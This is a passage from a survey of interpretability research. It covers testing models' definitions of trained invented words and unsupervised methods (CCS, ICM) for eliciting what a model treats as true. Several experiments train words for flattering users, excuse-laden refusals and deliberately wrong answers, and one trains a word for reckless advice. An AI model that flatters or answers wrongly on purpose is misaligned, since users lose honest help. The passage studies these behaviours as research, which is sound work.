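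The ranking of units also depends on the score. Kopf and colleagues found that neurons had more reliable descriptions than sparse autoencoder features, whereas Paulo and colleagues, using detection and fuzzing, found that the features did much better than neurons. They studied different models, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but a researcher looking for human concepts would start with neurons based on the first result and with features based on the second.

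PRISM doesn't penalize the extra length either. In a two-part code, each description after the first would have to save more bits in corrections than it takes to write, so a unit would keep about as many descriptions as it has meanings. PRISM always produces five. Kopf and colleagues found that raising the number improved each unit's best description but made the average description worse, because the extra groups split up patterns that belonged together.

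## Asking a model what an invented word means

Researchers can ask a model what a word means, which they can't do with a neuron. If they invented the word and chose its training examples, they also know what a correct definition would look like. Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven simple behaviours, asked the model to define them, and then replaced each word with its definition to see whether the model still behaved the same way.

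### Training the word

The position paper by Hewitt and colleagues had already sketched the method. The method expands the model's vocabulary $V$ to $V' = V \cup \{c\}$, where $c$ is the new word, and adds one column $E_c$ to the embedding matrix. Gemma can take the new word as input but cannot output it, because its output probabilities still cover only $V$. Training changes only $E_c$, so Gemma processes prompts without the word exactly as before.

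Each training example pairs a prompt $x$, which ends in "Give me a $c$ answer", with a chosen answer $y_c$ that shows the concept and a rejected answer $y_r$ that does not. For the simple concepts, Hewitt and colleagues used 700 questions from LIMA, a public set of instructions, and sampled three times for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, wrote the chosen answers when given an extra instruction such as "Be as concise as possible." Gemma's training prompts omit that instruction, so Gemma can learn the new word's meaning only from the answers.

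The training loss, called APO-up, compares the model with the current embedding, $p$, to the model with the starting embedding, $p_0$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_c \mid x)}{p_0(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y_r \mid x)}{p_0(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right) - \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y_c \mid x)}{p_0(y_c \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. This can happen even if both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. The second term counters this because it falls only when the chosen answer's own probability rises. Before training, every ratio is 1 and the loss is $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$.

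A plain likelihood loss, which only makes the chosen answers more probable, closed an average of 70% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training answers, compared with 92% for APO-up. Most of the difference came from three of the seven concepts, and the plain loss did slightly better for wrong answers.

These words were trained in a single sentence frame. Five of them averaged 101% in that frame but 75% when the request was phrased in other ways. When Hewitt and colleagues trained with ten phrasings and six negated ones, for about ten times as many steps, the average for other phrasings rose to 96%. The effect of a word trained with the basic recipe therefore depends partly on its original sentence frame, and asking what the word means puts it in a sentence that never occurred in training.

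The method also worked for five concepts drawn at random from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models. The five included references to islands and forms of the word "write". Answers to requests with the trained words scored between 1.54 and 1.91 overall on a scale from 0 to 2, close to the scores for answers Gemma gave when it read a description of the concept. However, the tests of Gemma's own definitions cover only the seven simple concepts.

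### Asking for a definition and checking it

Hewitt and colleagues call the model's account of a new word a self-verbalization. They collected short ones by asking for synonyms. For longer ones, they wrote a questionnaire that asks for five synonyms, a description of the responses the word stands for, the sentiment of the coming answer, and an instruction that would cause the same behaviour. Each of the four requests has three versions. They also wrote the first few words of each reply, so that Gemma had to continue from a phrase like "responses are characterized by". This produces a direct answer, but it also produces a definition even if the model doesn't have one.

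Gemini 2.5 Flash then read all twelve replies, along with Gemma's replies to an almost identical questionnaire without the new word, and condensed them into one paragraph of instructions.

A fluent definition may still be false, so Hewitt and colleagues tested each one by plug-in evaluation. They gave Gemma the definition instead of the trained word and measured how much of the concept returned:

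$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s(e) - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{train}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $s(e)$ is the average score of Gemma's answers under the explanation $e$, $s_{\text{base}}$ is the score of its normal answers, and $s_{\text{train}}$ is the score of the training answers. Depending on the concept, the score is a count of words or sentences, the share of words that are "like", or a language model's grade from 1 to 10. For short answers, Gemma's normal answers averaged 787.1 words, the training answers averaged 90.1, and the answers produced with the trained word averaged 54.0. The word closed $(54.0 - 787.1)/(90.1 - 787.1)$, or 105%, of the gap.

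The results below are percentages of the gap closed. The first synonym is the one that Gemma gave most often.

| Instruction behind the training answers | Trained word | Paragraph | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be verbose | 36 | 39 | −1 | 24 (voluminous) |
| Be concise | 105 | 110 | 36 | 58 (identical) |
| Answer in one sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 | 86 (statement) |
| Use "like" often | 103 | 32 | 2 | 5 (single) |
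| Flatter the user | 103 | 100 | 17 | 33 (unparalleled) |
| Refuse, with an excuse | 95 | 76 | 23 | 44 (nonfunctional) |
| Answer incorrectly | 103 | 127 | 13 | 24 (tiny) |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 25 | 39 |

### What the extra words buy

On average, the first synonym closes 25% of the gap and a paragraph closes 83%, but the paragraph is much longer. The one for wrong answers has 70 words. At 15 bits for each word chosen from a list of 33,000, it would take about 1,050 bits, compared with 15 for a synonym, although predictable wording would reduce the paragraph's total.

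Counting tokens is a misleading way to compare the trained word with English words, because one invented word can hold far more than one English word. The trained word looks the most efficient, at 92% for a single token, but its meaning is in a vector of thousands of numbers, which the model has to store. *Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) cites work by Kuratov and colleagues that packed 1,568 tokens of text into one such vector and recovered them.

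The single-word figures cover only the synonyms Gemma gave, and another English word might score much higher. For the word trained on concise answers, Gemma gave synonyms such as "precise" but not "short" or "brief". The best-synonym column is biased upward, because the best synonym is chosen using the same scores that the column reports.

Each of the seven concepts already had a short, correct explanation in the instruction that produced its training answers. One of these, "Be as concise as possible", is five words long. The paragraph produced by the questionnaire is many times longer, and adds that answers should avoid empathy and stick to any format the prompt implies. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared the original instructions with trained words on Mistral 7B, a different open model.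 For answers under 50 words, the instruction closed 94.8% of the gap and the trained word 95.5%. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the instruction did better, at 85.7% against 69.2%. A good human description existed in both cases, so if asking the model produces something longer or stranger, the problem is how the model was asked, not a limit of English.

Plug-in evaluation also gives too much credit to descriptions that overshoot the training data. The paragraph for concise answers shortened the model's answers to 22.6 words, well below the 90.1 in the training data, and scored 110%. If each concept's score were capped at 100%, the averages would fall to about 90% for the trained words and 78% for the paragraphs.

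The score of 127% for wrong answers is more troubling. The researchers had told Gemini to make the training answers "factually wrong, fatally flawed, or otherwise incorrect". Gemma described them as incomplete, incoherent or misspelled, and the resulting paragraph calls for random words and strings of characters. Such answers are certainly incorrect, so the grading model gave them 9.3 out of 10, compared with 7.6 for the training answers. But a person reading the paragraph would expect gibberish and miss an answer that was fluent but false. A single score can show that a description reproduces the measured property, but not that it leaves other properties unchanged.

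### The case of "lack"

The idea of testing definitions this way came from an apparent failure. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the project, describes an early experiment with a word trained on terse, one-sentence answers. The researchers thought the synonym "lack" was a negative result until they asked for "a lack answer". Gemma's average then fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap by the plug-in formula. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the same request for tiramisu, it replied with a recipe of four short sentences.

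Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning that people see no relation between it and the new word, but it has a similar effect on models. The effect in Gemma is real, but it is less clear what it shows about Gemma's concepts, partly because of how Gemma came up with the word. When asked for ten synonyms, Gemma first made up an etymology, saying that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". It then listed ten words for negation that followed from this etymology, including "no", "lack", "absence" and "void".

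The main experiments list "statement", "declaration" and "assertion" as synonyms for the single-sentence word. "Assertion" brought Gemma down to 13.1 sentences, closing 71% of the gap, slightly better than "lack". The two words have little in common for a human reader, and their scores are no reason to call either one Gemma's concept. This is a failure of identifiability, but it doesn't mean that any word would do, since "record" had no effect.

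Calling "lack" a "machine-only" synonym implies that people don't understand the word that way, but the evidence for this is the researchers' own reaction to it. Some readers might take "a lack answer" to mean a deficient or minimal one, and an experiment could find out how many. According to an online summary of the conference version, Hewitt and colleagues found that "lack" also cut GPT-5's answers from 29 sentences to 5.5, and that "laconic" sometimes appeared in its output. GPT-5 may have treated "lack" as a misspelling of "laconic", an ordinary English word for terse, in which case the synonym would not be machine-only.

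### Traces of the starting word

Synonyms such as "exact" and "precise" resemble "accurate", the starting word for concise answers. Similarly, "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "unique" resemble "single", the other starting word that Hewitt and colleagues used. The appendices do not discuss this resemblance, so the interpretation that follows is not the researchers' own.

The questionnaire replies contain more direct signs. When asked about the word for using "like" often, Gemma listed "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", then began to discuss "the concept of 'single'". When asked about the single-sentence word, it offered an example of an "accurate" answer "as you requested", although the request had not mentioned accuracy. Gemma correctly described the answers for that word as single complete sentences, which matches the training data. It also wrongly described them as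 exact quotations, and "exact" is close in meaning to "accurate".

A plausible reason is that gradient descent changes the new word's embedding only in ways that make the training answers more probable. Anything from the starting word that doesn't affect those answers can remain, and may affect how the model answers a different kind of question. The new word then has the effect it was trained to have, but the model's definition of it comes partly from the starting word.

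The scores fit this account fairly well. The five synonyms for the "like" word all resemble "single", and none closed more than 5% of the gap. For concise answers, the starting word "accurate" closed 27% by itself, so the 48% for "precise" seems weaker evidence of what Gemma had learned. Among the synonyms for flattery, "distinct" and "individual" had almost no effect, but "unrivaled" closed 25% and "unparalleled" 33%. Those last two words mean something like "single" with praise added, as a blend of the starting word and the concept would.

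Park and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. They initialized both of their invented words from "general", and neither set of synonyms resembles it. Mistral gave "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct" for short answers, and "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple" for the schoolchildren's answers. These are good descriptions, except that "momentary" and "fleeting" describe time rather than length. Unlike Hewitt and colleagues, they let the model write its new words as well as read them, and Mistral sometimes produced "Mutexpoitary" or "Poornessily" in its explanations. Park and colleagues suspect these were attempts at the invented word.

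In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tested models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, compared with Gemma's 4 billion. They trained a new word, which started as a copy of "thing", to mean reckless advice about extreme sports, and asked each model for one-word definitions 90 times. As a control, they asked the same questions about an untrained copy of "thing".

| Model | Trained word | Untrained copy of "thing" |
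|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | imbalance 24, slight 6, risky 4, wrong 4, careless 3, negligence 3 | object 77, item 8, entity 4 |
| Gemma 4 | understand 30, lied 19, succeed 14, lie 4, occurred 3 | object 90 |
| OLMo 3.1 | entity 20, object 16, thing 8, unknown 7, meta 6 | object 58, entity 27, item 5 |

Qwen's answers are partly right. Gemma's have moved away from "thing" but aren't close to danger, and OLMo still describes the word much as it describes the untrained copy. Yet all three models had learned the concept. When Africa and Holmes showed them pieces of advice and asked whether each had the new word's trait, or which of two had more of it, the models answered with 93% to 100% accuracy. OLMo could sort advice correctly by the new word while defining it as "entity" or "object", so a trace of the starting word in the definition doesn't mean that training failed.

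Unlike Hewitt and colleagues, they trained the model on questions about the word as well as requests for answers of that kind. In pilot runs, they trained two smaller Qwen models on requests alone. In 11 of 12 cases, the model could not both recognise the concept in other answers and compare those answers consistently. Self-verbalization may fail for the same reason, because requests can teach a model to produce a behaviour without teaching it to recognise that behaviour, and it needs something like recognition to describe it.

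In the large models, an explanation can also have a stronger effect than the word it explains. Before any further training, Qwen gave very dangerous advice when asked for "a careless answer", with an average danger score of 0.79 out of 1. Used alone as an instruction, the trained word multiplied the likelihood of a reckless answer relative to a safe one by only about 2 to 5, whereas the English instruction multiplied it by at least 50. "Careless" is a fair description of the training examples, but it has effects that the trained word lacks.

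### Who writes the definition

Two models produced the paragraphs in the main experiment, which matters for the "like" word. The trained word raised the share of "like" in Gemma's answers from 0.3% to 9.3%, slightly above the share in the training data, and the paragraph raised it to 3.1%. The direct descriptions that went into the paragraph were mostly wrong. Gemma said the answers focused on individual elements or contained a single isolated thought. But it wrote sentences full of "like" in the same questionnaire, because every question also asked for an answer of that kind.

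Gemini's summary includes an instruction to use "like" as a filler. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that Gemini based this instruction on how Gemma wrote, not on Gemma's descriptions of itself. If so, that part of the summary is an outside observer's description of sample text.

The flattery word follows a similar pattern, with a much better score. When Gemma was asked directly in three questions what such responses are like, it described them as robotic and overly formal in one reply and playful or witty in the others. It never mentioned praise, even as it complimented the user on a "fantastic and insightful inquiry". It came closer when asked about sentiment, mentioning warmth and admiration. Gemini's paragraph, which begins with an instruction to compliment the user, closes 100% of the gap.

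The 83% average therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of Gemma's self-knowledge alone. To separate Gemma's contribution from Gemini's, one could give Gemini ordinary answers produced with the trained word, without any self-descriptions, and ask for an instruction that would reproduce them. If that instruction did as well, the questionnaire would add nothing. The single-word synonyms avoid this problem because no second model edits them, and they average 25%.

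Research on fine-tuned models gives other reasons for caution. In its review of earlier work, *Imprint Reader* (2026) credits Betley and colleagues with finding partial awareness of learned behaviours, but two later studies suggest that this awareness can be very limited. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour under various conditions. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but it was 0.28 when the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. Their self-descriptions therefore contained some information, but hardly any of it was specific to the model giving them. Gemma's account of its wrong answers, which mentions truncated sentences and refusals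 to engage, may likewise describe bad chatbots in general.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a model to leave certain ingredients out of its recipes. Compliance rose from 4% to 90%, while the model's ability to list the constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Yet its verbal reports about avoiding particular ingredients were more accurate than a probe trained on its activations. What a model can report depends heavily on how the question is asked, which may also explain why Gemma's replies to the twelve questions disagree so much. One instruction Gemma proposed for giving a wrong answer was to write 500 to 700 words as a philosophical chatbot called Zenith.

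These studies changed the model's weights, whereas adding an invented word leaves them frozen. Gemma's ability to describe text is therefore intact, and the difficulty is connecting that ability to a new embedding. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* leaves open when that connection forms.

### Learning a word from its definitions

A word might be easier for a model to define if the model had learned it from definitions. Sastre and Rosá trained a token this way, on eight paragraphs about recasting, a teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a learner's sentence correctly without pointing out the error. They then told Llama 3.1 8B to use the technique when responding to children's English, identifying it by either the trained token, the ordinary word "recasting", or that word plus all eight paragraphs.

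When the child had made a mistake, the model recast it in 62% of cases with the token, 17% with the ordinary word, 94% with the full text and 23% with no instruction. The ordinary word mostly led the model to correct the child openly, which recasting is meant to avoid. This is almost the reverse of "lack", because here a correct human name produces the wrong behaviour. A search that relied on plug-in evaluation would reject "recasting" as an explanation of the token, even though the token's training data consisted of definitions of recasting.

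With the full text, the model "corrected" the child's sentence in 90% of cases where it was already correct, compared with 54% with the token. It also asked the required follow-up question only 63% of the time, compared with 98% with the token. A longer explanation can thus reproduce the intended behaviour better while making other behaviour worse, which a score for the intended behaviour alone would not show.

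Sastre and Rosá also trained a token on a 35-page article about a fictional tower in Montevideo. The model gave coherent summaries of a famous landmark in Uruguay, but it made up names, dates and heights. The model had already learned about the Eiffel Tower, and a token trained on that tower's encyclopedia article gave correct answers. A trained token seems mostly to select and combine what the model has already learned. Its definition may therefore sound broadly right but contain false details, and it would still pass a plug-in test of the general theme.

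### Three words trained together

In a final experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained three words jointly. "Short" and "numerical" stand for answers with less text and more digits. "Likely" stands for answers with a higher average probability under Gemini than a reference answer. People have no everyday word for this last property, which is defined by a model's probabilities. Some training examples asked for one property and others for two or three at once, so the combinations also helped train each word's embedding.

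Few-shot prompting, which puts five examples in the prompt, worked as well as or better than the trained words for "short" and "numerical", alone or together. The trained words worked better for "likely", succeeding 67% of the time compared with 28% for few-shot prompting. For requests that combined all three properties, the harmonic mean of the success rates was 0.48 with the trained words and 0.39 with few-shot prompting.

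It is harder to say what "likely" came to mean. The next table shows the percentage of answers with each property when the request used the trained words.

| Words in the request | Short | Numerical | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 74 | 33 | 72 |
| likely | 63 | 29 | 67 |
| numerical | 5 | 97 | 10 |
| numerical, likely | 4 | 77 | 24 |
| short, numerical | 40 | 89 | 55 |
| short, numerical, likely | 39 | 47 | 67 |

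Used alone, "likely" is almost indistinguishable from "short", and "short" produces slightly more likely answers than "likely" does. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the two words differ, because adding "likely" to "numerical" does not make the answers short. The table supports this, and adding "likely" also raises the share of likely answers from 10% to 24%. But it lowers the share of numerical answers from 97% to 77%, and from 89% to 47% when the request also includes "short". "Likely" could therefore mean something like "brief, or failing that, with fewer numbers", which people can easily understand.

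This suggestion depends on the combinations, because the word's behaviour on its own would have fitted "short" just as well. Recovering a whole invented lexicon would involve many such comparisons. Hewitt and colleagues report how well the three words control Gemma's answers, but not how Gemma would define "likely", the only concept in the study without a ready English word.

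## Requiring many answers to fit together

Hewitt and colleagues could check a definition because they had chosen what each word meant. Researchers usually have no such answer key. Someone who wants to know which of several thousand claims a model treats as true may have no correct labels to compare with, and if the claims are hard enough, people may be unable to label them. Some methods instead look for a set of answers that fit together, in the hope that the set that fits best will match the intended concept. Most of these methods return labels or a probe rather than a phrase, so a person still has to work out which concept the labels match.

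### A truth probe trained without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one answered "Yes" and the other "No", and records the model's activation at the end of each. The two activations differ in their last word as well as in whether the answer is true. To remove the first difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". A probe then converts the activations into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the two answers are true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

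$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, so the second term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to 0. Always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, while answering 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Training uses no labels, but the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy. Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2%, against 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to detect something that the misleading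 prompt had not changed.

### Finding concepts by their relations

In a blog post, Kaarel Hänni described CCS as one case of a general method of writing down the relations that a concept satisfies and then searching the model for features that satisfy them. This method resembles Ramsification in philosophy, which gives the new terms in a theory whatever meanings make its statements true most often. For example, if the theory is that electrons have charge and cause lightning, then "electron" means whatever best fits those statements. In CCS, the theory is that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and that each is close to fully true or fully false.

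The same method could look for a model's preferences, which nobody can label in advance. One relation it could use is that the value of a lottery equals the probability-weighted average of its prizes' values. But Hänni points out that the expected value of any quantity satisfies this relation, so the search might instead return the expected number of apples won. Hänni suspects that most theories also have convoluted interpretations that fit them well, and hopes to exclude these by searching only among features the model has learned. The post proposes many such experiments but reports no results from them.

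### Prominent features that are not truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters, satisfies the CCS relations perfectly. Let $h$ be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a loss of zero. The loss alone therefore cannot make a probe find truth. Which property the probe finds depends on which is most prominent in the activations and on how training proceeds. The proof doesn't show that a real probe can represent every such property, since probes of this kind are linear.

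Their experiments show this. They asked the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive, adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many CCS probes then predicted the added word perfectly, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more natural version, the prompt mentioned what a character, Alice, thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

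In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but gave no opinion about the test item. Almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give about companies, and most of the others gave the correct one. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so the differences in the concepts they found were artefacts of the search.

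Even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong name for what the probe in the second experiment detects. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe could be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the answer, which would explain the results equally well.

They also found that CCS mostly agrees with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. Much of the success of CCS may therefore come from pairing "Yes" with "No" and removing the average difference. They expect stricter consistency rules to have similar problems, because the beliefs of a political group or a fictional character can be as consistent as the truth, and representing those beliefs would help a model predict internet text.

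### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, responded to this criticism by requiring the labels to predict one another. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), works with a pretrained model's answers rather than its activations. It starts with unlabelled claims $x_i$, such as "this solution is correct", and looks for a label $y_i$, true or false, for each. To score a set of labels $D$, the model reads all the labelled claims except one and gives the probability of the missing label. Adding up the logarithms gives the mutual predictability:

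$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right)$$

A second term, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both labelled true. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

where $\alpha$ starts at 50 and sometimes drops to 20 or 30 to speed up the search. Two thousand claims have $2^{2000}$ possible labellings, so ICM searches step by step:

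1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, or returns to one that already has a label.
3. It gives this claim the label that the model finds most probable in light of the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the best.
5. It accepts the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, it accepts the change with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and, over time, with the number of steps taken.

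The search can correct bad starting labels because it can return to earlier claims. When all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell only moderately. ICM therefore did reasonably well when the starting point changed, unlike CCS in the experiments with Alice.

Wen and colleagues used the labels to train or prompt Llama 3 models and measured the models' accuracy on new examples. The table compares the results with those from human labels or the benchmark's answer key.

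| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1 (answer key) | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true? | 92.0 (answer key) | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 (human annotators) | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 (answer key) | 79.7 | not tested |

On the last task, five human annotators averaged only 60%. "Written by a man" is an ordinary human concept, but the model applies it to blog posts much more accurately than people can. So a concept can have a familiar name even when people can't check most of the individual labels.

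In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label pairs of chatbot replies, then used the labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about the same on average as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. The ICM labels always gave better results. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to how the model itself understands the task. If so, ICM found a concept that largely overlaps with the human one but has a different boundary, much as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would predict.

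### Why labelling everything "true" scores well

Wen and colleagues illustrate their score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. The sensible labels, in order, are false, true, false, and true.

Suppose a model that has read three of these labels gives the fourth a probability of 0.90. If all four labels were "true", the model would only have to repeat the same answer, and might give each label a probability of 0.95. These probabilities are invented, but identical labels will get the higher probability whenever repetition is easier to predict than the concept.

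| Labels | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Full score at α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 4 ln 0.90 = −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| true, true, true, true | 4 ln 0.95 = −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The formula counts each of the two contradictory pairs twice, but labelling everything "true" still has the higher full score. Wen and colleagues found the same problem in practice, where maximising $U$ alone left many contradictions. The repair in step 4 blocks the all-"true" labelling. Without the consistency rules, ICM almost always gave every pair of chatbot replies the same label, though this rarely happened on the truthfulness test.

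The consistency rules don't distinguish the sensible labels from their exact opposites, since neither set contains a contradiction. The choice between them has to come from the meaning the model has learned for the word "harmless". The prompt already names the concept, so part of ICM's success comes from that learned meaning.

### Mutual predictability is not description length

Suppose two labels always agree, and are equally likely to be both true or both false. A sender needs 1 bit to communicate the first label and none for the second. Mutual predictability conditions each label on the other, so it predicts both with certainty. The score is $\log 1 + \log 1 = 0$, as if the labels took no bits to send. A thousand labels that always agree would still take 1 bit to send and still score 0.

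Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, set out the general difference. They define the coherence of a set of labels as

$$\chi = \sum_{n} \log_2 P(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

where each label depends only on the ones before it. The sum is the logarithm of the joint probability, so $-\chi$ is the number of bits needed to write the labels down. ICM conditions each label on all the others, including later ones. In the example, this leaves out the bit that says which of the two labellings applies. A two-part code would charge for that bit as part of the definition.

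The omission can change which labelling scores highest. If "both true" has a probability of 0.9 and "both false" 0.1, the first takes 0.15 bits to encode and the second 3.32, but their mutual predictability is the same. A far-fetched concept can therefore score as well as a natural one if part of the labelling reveals the rest. Real models never predict with complete certainty, so a far-fetched concept usually loses some score, but less than its full length in bits. A high ICM score is not evidence that the labels follow the shortest explanation.

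The most coherent set of answers may not include the most likely answer to each question. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, the most popular sauces are mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, each chosen by 35% of people, but only 17.5% choose that combination. Mayonnaise on both, chosen by 30%, is the most coherent pair of answers.

Qiu and colleagues also prove that, among methods that penalise description length, the best guaranteed accuracy comes from measuring length with the distribution closest to the one that produced the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest available distribution. The guarantee requires some correct labels and weakens as their number falls. It applies to coherence rather than to ICM's score. It is also less useful if the model assigns higher probability to human mistakes than to the truth, which may happen if human beliefs are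 simpler to predict.

### How much the search contributes

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, created pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it, and asked Llama to judge which was better. ICM's labels were no better than chance. "Mentions the sun" is a short description of a human concept, and labels based on it would never contradict each other. ICM still failed to find it, because the model doesn't connect the sun with the quality of a poem and nothing in the prompt suggested that it should.

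It is unclear how much the search adds to what the prompt and the model already supply. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler methods on the same datasets. Prompts containing a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels carry no information about the concept, so the improvement must come from showing the model the kind of question and the form of the answer. Feeding the model's own predictions back in as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83–100% of the gap. This method never calculates mutual predictability, though it may raise it indirectly.

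They also found a flaw in the truthfulness test. Its consistency rule used the answer key, because it required answers with the same correct label to receive the same predicted label. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all appear as wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that isn't a seat of national government. The rule forces the labels for all four to match, so a model that labels one of them correctly must label the other three correctly too. The 90.9% in the table is therefore probably too high.

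Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On the chatbot replies, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without an answer key would not know to stop at the peak. Increasing the number of training examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 improved accuracy by around ten percentage points when the labels were correct, but the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at the larger size.

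### Tests where another feature is more prominent

The benchmarks in these studies are unusually favourable. They contain about as many true claims as false ones, every claim has a definite answer, and nothing in the text is more prominent than the concept of interest. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets without these advantages. They tested CCS, PCA, several kinds of prompt, and a probe trained on an easier task with known answers. They also fed predictions back into the prompt, which takes less compute than ICM, a method they didn't run.

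One dataset consisted of pairs of solutions to maths problems, with an added remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random. The remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Unusual punctuation in one of the solutions changed most results by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The professor's opinion had the largest effect, presumably because the model represents it most prominently.

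Two other datasets used naturally occurring features. LIAR contains political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about correctness, the answers from almost every method matched political leaning better than correctness. The only exceptions combined many PCA directions. The other dataset contains comments from a news site. Even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness, the answers from most methods matched toxicity about as closely or more closely.

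The professor's opinion, political leaning and toxicity are all human concepts, so in these tests the methods recovered something people would recognise, but not what the prompt asked for. The tests could not have shown much else, because Canavan and colleagues could only recognise features they had labels for. A method that followed an unfamiliar distinction would have looked inaccurate.

Unbalanced training data also caused problems on a task that involved telling safe sequences of computer commands from ones that download malware. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no method that relied on unlabelled examples exceeded 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The probe trained on an easier task reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On the maths problems, however, CCS did at least about as well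 when every training solution was wrong as when half were.

The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from differences among the maths solutions. The share is 50% when the maths and politics scores have the same distribution, and approaches 100% when the political scores cluster near the maths average. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well. In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they add that feeding predictions back into the prompt ended with all politically liberal answers labelled correct, which is a very consistent set of labels that follows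 the wrong concept.

Attempts to repair the methods have had limited success. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed a method in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that sorts activations into clusters and subtracts each cluster's average, to remove a distracting feature along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". Canavan and colleagues found that this had no appreciable benefit when the distraction was the professor's opinion. They also tried combining many probes and adding labelled examples from an easier task, both of which helped sometimes but not reliably. These failures would be hard to notice in real use, where no answer key exists.

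### Recovering a constructed vocabulary

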